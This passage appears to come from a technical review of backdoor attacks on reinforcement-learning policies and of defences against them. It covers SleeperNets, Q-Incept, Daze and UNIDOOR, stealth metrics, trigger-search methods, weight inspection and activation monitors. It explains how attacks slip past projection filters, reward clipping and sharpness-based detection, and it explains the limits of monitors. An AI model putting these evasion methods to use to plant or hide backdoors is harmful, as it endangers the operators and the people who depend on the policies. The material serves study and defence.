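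One example is a maze in which an invisible obstacle blocks the shortest path. One attacker trains with the left half of the obstacle and another with the right half, so the path stays partly open for both. An honest agent that learns from both attackers then takes a longer route, even when there is no obstacle. This shows damage to ordinary performance rather than a behaviour that stays hidden until someone presents a trigger.

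The attack in the Breakout and Seaquest experiments is closer to a backdoor. The averaged policies scored much lower with the trigger than without it, and the drop was similar to what a single attacker causes with TrojDRL. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a defender could detect the fragments.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. Gao and colleagues show that the averaged policy's action probabilities differ from those of the intended backdoor by at most 2*LB*. Any two sets of probabilities differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the bound is informative only if *LB* is below 1. It also does not tighten with more training or more agents.

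Splitting the trigger into parts should not help it get past the filter, although Gao and colleagues did not test this. If every part lies in *E*<sup>⊥</sup>, so does their sum, and the projection removes all of it. The attack also does not resolve the question of rare triggers, because it is based on the assumption that triggers lie in directions normal states do not use.

### Control programs for mobile networks

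In open radio access networks, mobile operators can run third-party control programs called xApps, some of which are policies trained by reinforcement learning. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the filter to these policies. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as bit rates, error rates and signal strength, at each of 20 successive time steps. The filter keeps 20 of the resulting 160 directions. It also raises an alarm if the discarded part of an observation is larger than in 99% of clean samples.

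Uddin and colleagues trained policies on recorded network data with four published attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. To make the trigger, they started with a disturbance that makes the connection look worse, with lower bit rates and more errors. For the main experiment, they removed the part of this disturbance that lay in the safe subspace, so the trigger met Bharti and colleagues' assumption by construction.

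Under these conditions, the filter restored the full return for all four attacks. Given one triggered and one clean observation at random, the alarm scored the triggered one higher 98% to 100% of the time.

#### Full recovery from eight samples

The default was 2,048 clean states, but Uddin and colleagues report full recovery with *n* as low as 8. They call these eight "states" in one place and "episodes" in another. Eight states can vary in at most seven directions around their average, so they cannot define the 20 directions the filter is supposed to keep, but eight episodes of 50 steps would provide up to 400 states.

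The task also makes recovery unusually easy. The policy has only two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that harms it, so the correct action is always the same. A filter could erase everything useful in the observation and still get a perfect result, as long as the policy chose "maintain" based on what was left. In Breakout, by contrast, the filtered observation must still show where the ball is.

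Two other results support this reading. When Uddin and colleagues raised the fixed penalty for the harmful action from 0.06 to 0.12, the return under attack fell from −2.54 to −4.91. The drop of 2.37 equals the extra penalty of 0.06 per step, summed over 50 discounted steps. The damage therefore grows with a penalty written into the reward, whatever happens in the network. They also estimated the safe subspace from data in which 10% of the observations were contaminated. The resulting directions were nearly perpendicular to the clean ones, about 79 degrees away on average, yet the filter still restored the full return. Which directions the filter keeps seems to matter little in this task.

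#### Triggers inside the safe subspace

Uddin and colleagues then used the whole disturbance as the trigger, including the part in the safe subspace. They measured how much of each trigger Δ lay outside it:

$$\eta=\frac{\|\mathrm{Proj}_{E^{\perp}}\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The table shows this value and the share of the lost return that the filter recovered.

| Attack | η | Return recovered |
|---|---|---|
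| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Uddin and colleagues call η an energy fraction, but the formula compares lengths. By Pythagoras' theorem, a trigger with an η of 67.4% still has 73.9% of its length inside the safe subspace, which helps explain why the filter did so little against SleeperNets. (Another table in the same paper gives a recovery of 7.5% for what appears to be the same test.)

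Four data points cannot establish their conclusion that η alone predicts recovery, especially since the attacks also differ in how they poison training. The broader finding is more secure because it follows from the geometry. Any part of a trigger that lies in the safe subspace reaches the policy unchanged.

The alarm failed along with the filter. For three of the attacks, it did little better than chance, and for TrojDRL the triggered observations often looked more normal than the clean ones. A small neural network separated triggered from clean observations perfectly, but it had trained on examples of both, and a user who does not know the trigger has no triggered examples to train on.

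Of the filter's tests, this one comes closest to a trigger that could arise by itself, since real connections also get worse. But Uddin and colleagues added the disturbance artificially and do not report how often genuine measurements resemble it. Real connections might produce that combination of readings often, rarely or never.

The filter also depends on clean calibration data. With 10% contamination, recovery from the BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger's direction became part of the safe subspace. An operator can keep an artificial trigger out of a test network, but a rare trigger is harder to rule out because the network may produce it without an attacker.

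#### Replacing the linear filter

Uddin and colleagues also tried an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct clean observations. Because it is not limited to flat subspaces, it can learn that certain readings do not occur together even when each is ordinary. It recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return, including for the three attacks that the linear filter had failed to stop.

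This is the most promising result for triggers made of ordinary features, but it comes from the same two-action task. An autoencoder trained on normal connections tends to turn a bad reading into a healthy one, which is enough to make the policy choose "maintain". If the bad reading were genuine, the policy would be acting on false information. The experiment could not have shown this problem, because no situation in it required a different action.

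## 2023 to 2026: how stealth is defined and measured

Researchers call a backdoor "stealthy" when its trigger lies inside the safe subspace and so gets past the filter, or when so few episodes reach the trigger that an ordinary test misses it. They also use the word for attacks that alter very little training data. An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a backdoor triggered in the north-west corner of the warehouse barely changes the average return, but anyone who counts visits in the training log will find it.

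### Five quantities called stealth

Three of the quantities are the clean-return gap, $J(\pi_{\text{clean}})-J(\pi_{\text{backdoored}})$, the poisoning rate and the *accidental activation rate*, which is the share of episodes in which the backdoor activates by accident. If the target behaviour is an ordinary action, such as moving right in Breakout, the tester has to subtract the rate at which a clean policy does the same. The other two quantities concern the trigger:

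- The *distance of the trigger from normal data* can be a Mahalanobis distance, as in the traffic experiments of 2020, or simply the share of the image that changes. A six-by-six-pixel mark covers about 0.5% of an 84-by-84-pixel screen.
- The *exposure at run time* is the number of steps on which the attacker has to show the trigger, divided by the length of the run.

| Measure | A low value makes detection harder for | Who may still detect the backdoor |
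|---|---|---|
| Clean-return gap | A trainer who watches the learning curve, or a tester who compares averages | A tester who examines single episodes |
| Accidental activation rate | A tester who waits for failures, or an operator who watches the policy run | Someone who inspects the training data |
| Poisoning rate | Someone who inspects a sample of the training data | A tester, if the backdoor activates by accident |
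| Distance of the trigger | A data inspector, or an operator who monitors observations | A tester who meets the trigger in normal operation |
| Exposure at run time | An operator who watches the policy run | Anyone who checks the data or the policy before use |

Published success rates give little information about exposure. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measures success by recording a normal episode, adding the trigger to every observation and calculating how likely the policy is to take the target action. The result is the chance of success at a single step. An attack that needs ten target actions in a row works less often. If each has an independent 93% chance of success, all ten succeed only 48% of the time. In a Bitcoin-trading task, the target action bets everything on a fall in the price, but the policy can reverse the bet the next day, so a trigger shown once risks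 only one day's price change.

### The objective behind three attacks

SleeperNets is the first of three attacks from the same group at Northeastern University. The second, Q-Incept, comes from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the third, Daze, is the untrusted-simulator attack that Rathbun and colleagues published in 2026. All three have the same two goals. Let *S* be the set of normal states, δ(*s*) the state *s* with the trigger added and *a*<sup>+</sup> the target action. The *value* *V*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) is the average discounted return that a policy π collects from state *s* onwards. With a finite number of states and actions, the goals are:

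$$\max\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\tilde\pi\big(a^{+}\mid\delta(s)\big),\qquad \min\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big|V_{\tilde\pi}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)\big|$$

The left expression is the attack success rate. The right one is the stealth objective, which compares the backdoored policy π̃ with a clean policy π in the unaltered task.

The stealth objective gives every state equal weight, however seldom the policy visits it, so it is much stricter than the clean-return gap. Suppose the warehouse robot starts once in each of the 24 squares other than the dock. The backdoor in the north-west corner lowers the score by about 100 points when the robot starts there, and the average difference over the 24 squares is about 4.7 points. The gap is only about 0.01 points when the robot starts from its normal square.

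The experiments in these papers use the more lenient standard and report the return from the task's normal starting states. The choice of standard makes little difference for the triggers they tested, because the triggered states lie outside *S*. But for a rare trigger inside *S*, whether the backdoor counts as stealthy depends on the standard used.

### SleeperNets: rewards that depend on the future

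An attacker can add a fixed reward of *c* for the target action and −*c* for any other, as in TrojDRL, but how large *c* must be depends on the task. Suppose the ordinary action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary action is worth 99, so *c* must exceed 49.5 to make the target action the better choice. Large fixed rewards can also distort normal play. In one of Rathbun and colleagues' examples, the agent takes a slower route to the finish because it meets more triggers along the way and collects more of the attacker's rewards.

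SleeperNets replaces the reward in a triggered state with one that cancels the future:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and *s*′ is the next state. In the example, the ordinary action now earns −99 at once and 99 later, for a total of 0, while the target action earns a total of 1. The attacker also corrects the reward on the preceding step so that the trigger does not make the state before it look better or worse than it is.

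This calculation requires the value of the next state, which the attacker does not know. The attacker therefore waits until an episode ends and uses the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Earlier attacks had to decide whether and how to alter each step as it happened.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in the triggered states of the altered task if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also prove that it is optimal in the normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An optimal policy for the altered task therefore has a success rate of 100% and a clean-return gap of zero.

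The proofs assume the attacker knows the exact values, can set rewards of any size and uses a trigger that never occurs in the normal environment. They apply only to optimal policies, which limited training seldom produces. They also give no guarantee about situations outside *S*, such as the unfamiliar grids where Yang and colleagues found accidental activations in 2019. In practice, the attacker needs control over the training process, for example through a compromised server.

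The requirement that triggered and normal states never overlap keeps the user's reward and the attacker's reward from competing for the same state. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to work without this condition as long as triggered states are sufficiently rare in normal training, but their experiments do not test this. In a robot-driving task called Safety Car, for instance, the trigger makes the distance sensors report four vases around the robot, which cannot happen normally because the environment contains only one.

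#### Best settings and other settings

SleeperNets reached an attack success rate of 100% in all six test environments. The attacker could alter at most 0.005% of the observations in the trading task, 0.03% in two Atari games and 0.5% in the other three environments. Rathbun and colleagues also paused poisoning whenever the current success rate was 100%, which lowered the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in trading. The poisoned policies achieved at least 96.5% of a clean policy's return.

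These figures come from the attack's best setting in each environment. In Safety Car, the success rate was 100% in all six settings, but the normal return ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% of the clean level. In a car-racing game, the success rate ranged from 22.3% to 100%. An attacker could select the best policy in the same way, but the best-setting figures don't show how much work that takes.

The clean-return gap is also hard to measure with three training runs per setting. The 96.5% result had a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points, so it is compatible with either no loss of return or a substantial one.

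### Q-Incept: rewards that stay in the normal range

An attack with a low poisoning rate can still be detected if its altered data look strange. Rewards in the Atari game Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but the altered rewards in SleeperNets and TrojDRL ranged from about −5 to +6. Someone inspecting the data could find them by flagging every reward outside the normal range. Many training programs also *clip* rewards, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself.

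In the example above, clipping defeats both attacks because the target action can earn at most 1, while the ordinary action is still worth 99. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often would not help the attacker, because it does not change that action's value.

Q-Incept changes the training records instead. After an episode ends, the attacker picks steps on which the agent's action turned out especially well, adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action, so that the target action seems to have led to the good outcome. In the example, the target action appears to be worth 100, because the record shows a reward of 1, which is within the normal range, followed by the 99 that the ordinary action actually earned. The attacker also picks steps with bad outcomes, leaves the recorded action unchanged and assigns the lowest normal reward.

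The theorems in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* again guarantee full success and an optimal policy in normal states, now with rewards inside the normal range. They assume the attacker knows the best action in every state, but in practice the attacker has to learn it by training a second network during the attack. In Highway Merge, a driving task, replacing this network with one trained in advance raised the success rate from 61.6% to 93.4%.

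With clipped rewards and a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Q-Incept succeeded in 100% of cases in Q\*bert, compared with 55.6% for SleeperNets and 22.5% for TrojDRL. Q-Incept also reached 100% in four other tasks at poisoning rates of 0.1% to 0.3%. The two remaining tasks needed higher poisoning rates, and it reached 93.2% at a rate of 1% in CAGE-2, a network-defence simulation, and 61.6% at a rate of 10% in Highway Merge.

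The attack also seems to require a minimum poisoning rate. In Q\*bert, it still succeeded 98.3% of the time at a rate of 0.03%, but only 21.1% of the time at 0.01%.

A lower poisoning rate did not always mean a higher normal return. In Pacman, policies poisoned with Q-Incept averaged 583 points at a rate of 0.3% and 457 at 0.1%. The simulator paper of 2026 reports 629 for clean policies, with a standard deviation of 237 between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Either way, a low poisoning rate is not evidence that the clean-return gap is small.

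Rewriting actions can leave traces of a different kind. On roughly half of the altered steps, and up to 87% of them in CAGE-2, the recorded action differs from the one the agent took. In a deterministic simulator, an inspector could replay the recorded actions and find that they do not lead to the recorded states. The extra network also slows training: on one test machine, the program ran 730 simulation steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with SleeperNets. A trainer who knows the normal speed could notice the difference.

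#### A trigger designed to survive the filter

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* also tests Bharti and colleagues' filter. The filter lowered the attack success rate of an ordinary checkerboard trigger in Q\*bert to 18% while the policy kept playing well, but the filter left a visible smudge where the checkerboard had been.

An attacker can exploit this by running the same filter during training and teaching the policy to respond to the smudge. At run time, the attacker shows the original checkerboard, and the user's filter turns it into the smudge. No filter setting stopped this attack without ruining play. The attack needs part of the original trigger to survive the filter, so it would not work with a trigger that lies entirely outside the safe subspace.

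### Daze: an attack without access to rewards

Both earlier attacks require access to the training data, which the supplier of a simulator may not have. In Daze, the simulator makes disobedience costly by taking control away from the agent:

1. With a small probability at each step, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, or something close to it, the simulator does not carry out the action. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues as if nothing had happened.
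3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator executes random actions in place of the agent's for several steps. The further the agent's action was from the target, the longer this lasts. A second mark in the observation shows the agent that it is in this "dazed" condition.

Random actions usually earn less than sensible ones, so the agent learns to obey the trigger from the user's own reward function. The theorems state that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and is also optimal in the original task. They assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy and that the triggered and dazed states are different from all normal ones.

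The table shows results for agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are simulated robot-control tasks. In Intersection, a wheeled robot crosses a junction, and in Waiter, a robot carries a ball to a table.

| Task | Steps with the trigger | Dazed steps | Success rate | Clean return | Backdoored return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
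| Half Cheetah | 1.0% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,736.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Hopper | 1.0% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,085.4 | 2,321.5 |
| Reacher | 1.0% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Intersection | 1.0% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 238.4 | 226.7 |
| Waiter | 1.0% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 441.3 | 392.7 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 17,322 | 18,052 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 628.7 | 591.8 |

Rathbun and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the share of steps with the trigger and list the dazed steps separately. Under the broader definition, which counts every altered step, the rate in Intersection was about 3.3% instead of 1%. Comparisons between attacks at "the same poisoning rate" therefore depend on which definition is used.

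Backdoored policies did not consistently have lower returns than clean ones. Their returns were 11% lower in Waiter and 11% higher in Hopper, with five training runs each and large differences between runs. The same paper's comparison with Q-Incept also needs some caution, because the stated poisoning rate is 0.3% but the returns listed for Q-Incept are identical to those in the 2025 paper for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

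Rathbun and colleagues also ran backdoored policies on physical robots, which they believe is the first demonstration of this kind. In recorded runs of the Intersection task, the robot accelerated, almost never turned, and crashed into the other robot when the trigger was present.

A trainer might notice that the simulator sometimes ignores an action or carries out a different one. But trainers often randomize a simulator's behaviour so that policies can cope with real hardware, and an attacker could disguise the changes as this randomization. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators whose code the user can inspect.

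### Comparing actions as well as returns

Two policies can earn the same return by acting differently. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues define stealth by the actions themselves:

$$\min_{\tilde\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S\setminus S^{\dagger}}\Big[D\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here *S*<sup>†</sup> is the set of triggered states, and *D* measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. *D* can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical.

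This measure can reveal a change that does not reduce return. It needs a baseline, because two clean policies from separate training runs may also choose different actions. The average leaves out the triggered states, so it does not limit how often normal operation reaches them. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues' conditions for traffic controllers did not limit this either.

For their main comparison, Ma and colleagues use returns. They scale normal performance so that 1 is full performance, and combine it with the attack success rate in a harmonic mean:

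$$\text{combined score}=\frac{2\cdot\text{normal performance}\cdot\text{success rate}}{\text{normal performance}+\text{success rate}}$$

The two quantities are interchangeable in the combined score. A policy with a normal performance of 0.75 and a success rate of 100% scores 0.857, and so does a policy with a normal performance of 1 and a success rate of 75%. A user would soon see that something is wrong with the first policy but would see no loss in the second. Judging stealth therefore requires the two numbers separately.

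UNIDOOR's main innovation is to use both normal performance and the attack's success rate to adjust the poisoning during training. The attacker starts poisoning after the policy has begun to learn its normal task. If normal performance falls below a preset schedule, the attacker lowers the reward for the target action, and if the success rate falls behind, the attacker raises it. In the tests with one backdoor per policy, the reward rule from another attack, BadRL, preserved more normal performance than UNIDOOR (0.984 versus 0.939), but its success rate was only 29.8%, compared with 85.0% for UNIDOOR. UNIDOOR's average success rate fell to 67.7% when Ma and colleagues planted several backdoors in each policy.

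### Choosing states by cost, by extremeness or by rarity

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) has a rule for deciding when to poison. As Rathbun and colleagues describe it, the attacker first trains a separate network to estimate the long-term return of each action, then adds the trigger in states where the target action would do the most damage. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, the damage is:

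$$\max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,a^{+})$$

This formula does not include the visitation distribution. On the bottom row of the warehouse floor, the robot loses about 2.25 points for one wrong move north, because it has to come back down. In the north-west corner, it loses 1 point for the same move, because it only bumps into the wall. The rule therefore favours the squares that the robot visits most and ranks the rarely visited corner last. BadRL's rule also selects when an artificial mark appears in training, and the selected states do not themselves become triggers.

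States where a wrong action does serious harm can still be scarce in some tasks. In Highway Merge, so few states met BadRL's standard that the attack seldom altered any data, and its success rate in Rathbun and colleagues' tests was only 0.2%. They had replaced BadRL's optimised trigger with a fixed pattern, which probably put it at a disadvantage. But the result shows that a very low poisoning rate can mean that the policy never learned the backdoor.

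Ma and colleagues' CartPole trigger, a cart position of −4.8, is an extreme value that is unreachable rather than rare. Extreme values are not always rare. For example, a lorry with a speed limiter may spend most of a motorway journey at its top speed.

Ma and colleagues describe the triggered states as a minimal portion of the state space, but this refers to the number of states, not how often the policy visits them. The warehouse robot usually acts on four squares, which make up 16% of the floor but account for 89% of its steps. An attacker who wants a rare trigger has to run a clean policy and count how often it visits each state.

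### Stealth as a limit on the attacker

An attacker can also treat stealth as a limit to stay within. Kiourti and colleagues had already capped the loss of normal return in 2020, and a planning formulation from 2025 puts a stealth constraint on the attacker's optimisation. In planning, the rules of the environment are known, so the attacker can calculate a policy's return without estimating it from test runs. A constraint on the clean-return gap has this general form:

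$$\max_{\tilde\pi}\;J_{\text{attacker}}(\tilde\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

This constraint barely restricts rare triggers, because rarity alone keeps the gap small. If ε is 0.05, which is 1% of the warehouse robot's average return, any trigger the robot reaches in fewer than one in 2,120 episodes satisfies the constraint, whatever the target behaviour.

How small ε has to be depends on how many episodes the tester runs. A reward-poisoning attack published in 2025 lowered the return without the trigger by 2.18% in Hopper and 4.59% in Walker2D, another simulated walking task. With the trigger, the losses were 82.31% and 71.27%. If returns have a standard deviation of 20% of the average across episodes, and the tester knows the clean average exactly, the loss without the trigger would be twice its standard error after about 76 episodes in Walker2D and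 about 340 in Hopper.

A tester who finds such a gap still has to determine its cause, because separate training runs of a clean policy can differ by more, as the standard deviations in the SleeperNets and Daze experiments show.

### Equal averages, different episodes

Two hypothetical policies control a delivery robot that can earn up to 100 points per trip. Policy A has no backdoor, drives cautiously and earns 99 points on every trip. Policy B has a backdoor. It drives slightly faster and normally earns 100 points, but on one trip in 100 it meets a scene that resembles its trigger, drops its load and earns nothing. Both policies average 99 points per trip.

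| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Does it reveal the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 99 | 99 | No, however many trips the tester runs |
| Standard deviation of the return | 0 | 9.9 | Yes, once the sample contains a failure |
| Accidental activation rate | 0 | 1% | Yes, with a probability of 95% after about 300 trips |
| Difference in action probabilities | – | Above zero even on ordinary trips | Yes, but faster driving also contributes |

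The stealth objective in the three Northeastern papers would also show the difference if the tester could calculate it. The objective averages absolute differences, so the one point policy B gains on most trips does not cancel the 99 points it loses on the others. The poisoning rate and the trigger's distance from normal data do not help, because the tester cannot measure either from returns.

Like policy B, the clean policy C earns 100 points on 99% of trips and drops its load on the rest, but it fails because its gripper slips at random. The two policies have the same average, standard deviation and failure rate, and no statistic calculated from their returns alone can separate them.

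To tell policies B and C apart, the tester has to look at which trips fail. Policy B fails every time the scene appears, while policy C fails on one in 100 trips whether or not the scene appears. If the scene appears on 1% of trips, two failures of policy C would both happen on trips with the scene only once in 10,000 cases. In practice the evidence is weaker, because the tester does not know in advance which scene matters. Two failed trips can share many features by chance, such as the weather, the load or the time of day, and the tester has to retest each shared feature to find out which one causes the failure.

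## 2022 to 2026: looking for a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A tester who compares failed trips has to wait until the trigger appears. Since 2022, researchers have developed ways to look for it actively. Before deployment, a user can search for situations in which the policy fails, or examine the network itself. During deployment, a monitor can watch the policy and raise an alarm when something looks abnormal. (Projection onto the safe subspace also works during deployment, but it alters every observation, whether or not a trigger is present.)

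Rare triggers are hard to detect with either approach. A search has to reach a state that ordinary testing almost never reaches, and a monitor has to pick out one triggered episode among thousands of harmless ones.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (2023) looks for a trigger made of an opponent's moves by training a new opponent against the suspect policy, which stays fixed. The new opponent earns reward when the suspect policy loses reward.

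Each practice game has two phases. The opponent first moves freely for *N* steps, where *N* is 10 for two-legged robots and 40 for four-legged ones. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect policy's rewards. The opponent learns to maximise:

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}r_t+\gamma^{N}R_N$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the suspect policy's reward. The final term *R*<sub>N</sub> is a bonus if a two-legged robot falls over or a four-legged one receives unusually little reward, and a penalty otherwise. The waiting phase is necessary because a failure takes time to show. In preliminary tests, an activated policy's rewards looked clearly abnormal only after about 40 steps.

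The test covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each of the contests from *BACKDOORL*. The search's success depended on its random starting conditions, so it was repeated from 500 random seeds. Within 2,000 training rounds, it found a trigger from at least 11.6% of seeds for four-legged robots and 36.6% for two-legged ones. It found none in clean policies. If the seeds are independent, a user with an 11.6% success rate per seed needs 25 seeds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger.

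The search often found moves that differed from the attacker's but still made the victim fail. The method therefore benefits from the same imprecision that causes accidental activation, because a policy that reacts to many near misses gives the search more moves to find.

### Searching a tree of moves

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search for the moves directly instead of training an opponent. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that many game-playing programs rely on. Each branch of the tree is a possible action by the opponent, and the search repeats four steps:

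1. Follow the most promising branches to a state that the search has not fully explored.
2. Try a new action there. With a fixed probability, choose it at random. Otherwise, choose one close to the most damaging action so far.
3. Simulate what the suspect policy does next and how much reward it loses.
4. Pass this result back up the tree, so that later attempts concentrate on the branches with the greatest losses.

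The user then replays the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure. The search needs a simulator but no access to the network's weights.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two races from *BACKDOORL* and on a simulated mobile network with a backdoored base-station controller. They divided the network policies into three groups by how readily the backdoor responded. The table shows the share of 500 seeds from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

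| Task | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four legs | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, two legs | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the four-legged race, random actions worked almost as well as PolicyCleanse, so the trigger there was not hard to find. The last row is more informative. If every episode had the same chance of success, random actions would find a trigger about once in 66,000 episodes and Plan2Cleanse about once in 750. However, "responds rarely" describes how often the policy reacts to the trigger, not how often the trigger occurs in normal operation.

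Chen and colleagues also ran the full search on clean policies in every environment and found no valid triggers. This suggests that the search rarely, if ever, flagged ordinary weaknesses as backdoors in the tasks they tested.

The tests of these two searches are some of the most relevant to rare triggers in this section, because an opponent can make the triggering moves without tampering with the observation. But neither experiment measured how often normal opponents make those moves. Plan2Cleanse's Atari tests used only added patches as triggers.

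### Whether a search can reach a rare state

Guided search is better than random testing only if some failed attempts come closer to the trigger than others and the return reflects this. Suppose that in Colorful Memory each correctly coloured wall square makes the agent a little more likely to choose the wrong object, and that the tester can set the colours and measure this tendency. The tester can then find the nine-square pattern in at most 46 tests by changing one square at a time. If only the complete pattern has an effect, the tester may have to try all 10,077,696 possible patterns.

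An experiment in *PolicyGuard* supports this reasoning. Guo and Huang replaced trained backdoors with ordinary program code that switched to a separate failing policy when the trigger appeared. The code responded only to the exact trigger, so near misses had no effect. PolicyCleanse had averaged 0.718 at telling triggered steps from clean ones in four contests with trained backdoors. Against the coded switch it scored 0.503, about the same as guessing (0.5).

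Negative training makes a trained backdoor less likely to respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger, so it probably makes guided search harder too, though none of these experiments tested this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss low-probability triggers and suggest repeating it with different seeds.

Some states are rare only because they require unlikely events, and a tester who controls the simulator can choose those events. The warehouse robot's quickest way to the north-west corner is to slide north four times in a row. A search that chooses at each step whether the robot slides has only 16 combinations to try for the first four steps. Neither PolicyCleanse nor Plan2Cleanse searches over random events, but a tree search that did so would be well suited to finding rare triggers.

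Both methods also work only if the return falls soon enough. PolicyCleanse would miss a target behaviour that begins 100 steps after the trigger, because it checks only the first 50. A car that drives to the wrong destination may lose little reward on the way. Chen and colleagues let the user define other bad outcomes as signals, but the user must then guess what the attacker wants.

### Examining the network

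Inspecting the weights is useful for rare triggers because the inspector doesn't have to reach the trigger state. IARPA's TrojAI programme ran public challenges of this kind with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants received trained policies and had to build a program to identify the ones with backdoors. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* describes a reinforcement learning challenge with 300 policies for training and testing, all for a grid world with lava.

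One entry, by Acharya and colleagues, measured how sensitive a network's estimate of each action's advantage is to changes in the observation. A second program learned from labelled examples which patterns of sensitivity indicate a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues report that the entry succeeded in the two lava rounds of July and August 2023, but give no scores. They describe the triggers in the challenge as in-distribution. That description fits the lava cross in the randomized grid but not the out-of-range observations in the simpler LavaWorld.

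The challenge format favours the inspector because participants could learn from many policies with known backdoors, all trained on similar tasks. Someone who downloads a single driving policy has no such collection, and Vyas and colleagues doubt that most users could afford to train that many policies.

A trainer can also look for signs of a backdoor while the policy is learning. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 14,664 combinations of task, attack and training technique, and found that backdoor attacks disturb the *sharpness* of the loss landscape, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. The range of sharpness values was about seven times as wide with an attack as without one. But normal sharpness varies so much between tasks that no single alarm threshold would work for all of them.

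An attacker can also suppress this sign by training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a standard technique that steers the network towards flat regions of the loss landscape. SAM reduced the sharpness caused by the attacks to about 2% of its former value on average. It also strengthened the backdoors. When the attacker tampered with a finished policy for a simulated robot, SAM raised the average attack success rate from 17.8% to 32.6%. The triggers in this study were changes the attacker made to the observation, not naturally rare states.

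In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can find by querying the classifier or, for some kinds of model, even by examining its weights. No efficient general test can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor, but the backdoors that ordinary poisoning produces in reinforcement learning policies may still be detectable.

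### Monitoring the network's activity

A monitor has to react when the trigger appears, but it does not have to find the trigger beforehand. Vyas and colleagues built a monitor for agents in Ashcraft and Karra's grid world, with the lava cross as the trigger. Without the trigger, the clean agent and the backdoored agent each completed about 95% of 1,000 episodes.

Vyas and colleagues first compared the backdoored agent's network activity when it saw the cross with that when it saw the goal. Many of the 256 units they examined differed significantly. They then ran 10,000 episodes without the trigger and recorded the normal range of 64 units. The best version of the monitor treats a unit as abnormal if its value is in the lowest or highest 2% of those recorded, and raises an alarm if too many units are abnormal.

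This version caught 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. It used the best of nine pairs of limits, each with 80 possible alarm thresholds. A user could use clean episodes alone to choose a threshold that gives 3% false alarms, but would not know which pair of limits catches the most triggered episodes.

The lava cross is a reachable trigger, but Vyas and colleagues do not report how often it forms by chance or how often the monitor raises an alarm when a clean agent sees it. An unusual arrangement of lava might produce unusual activity in any network, so the monitor may be detecting unusual scenes rather than backdoors.

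### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often the trigger appears. Let *p* be the share of episodes that contain the trigger. The share of alarms that are real is:

$$\frac{0.92\,p}{0.92\,p+0.03\,(1-p)}$$

If the trigger appears in one episode out of 10,000, then in 10,000 episodes the monitor raises 0.92 real alarms on average and about 300 false ones, so about one alarm in 330 is real. The table shows the result for other trigger frequencies, including that of the nine-square wall pattern in Colorful Memory.

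| Episodes that contain the trigger | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 in 10,077,696 | 1 in 329,000 |

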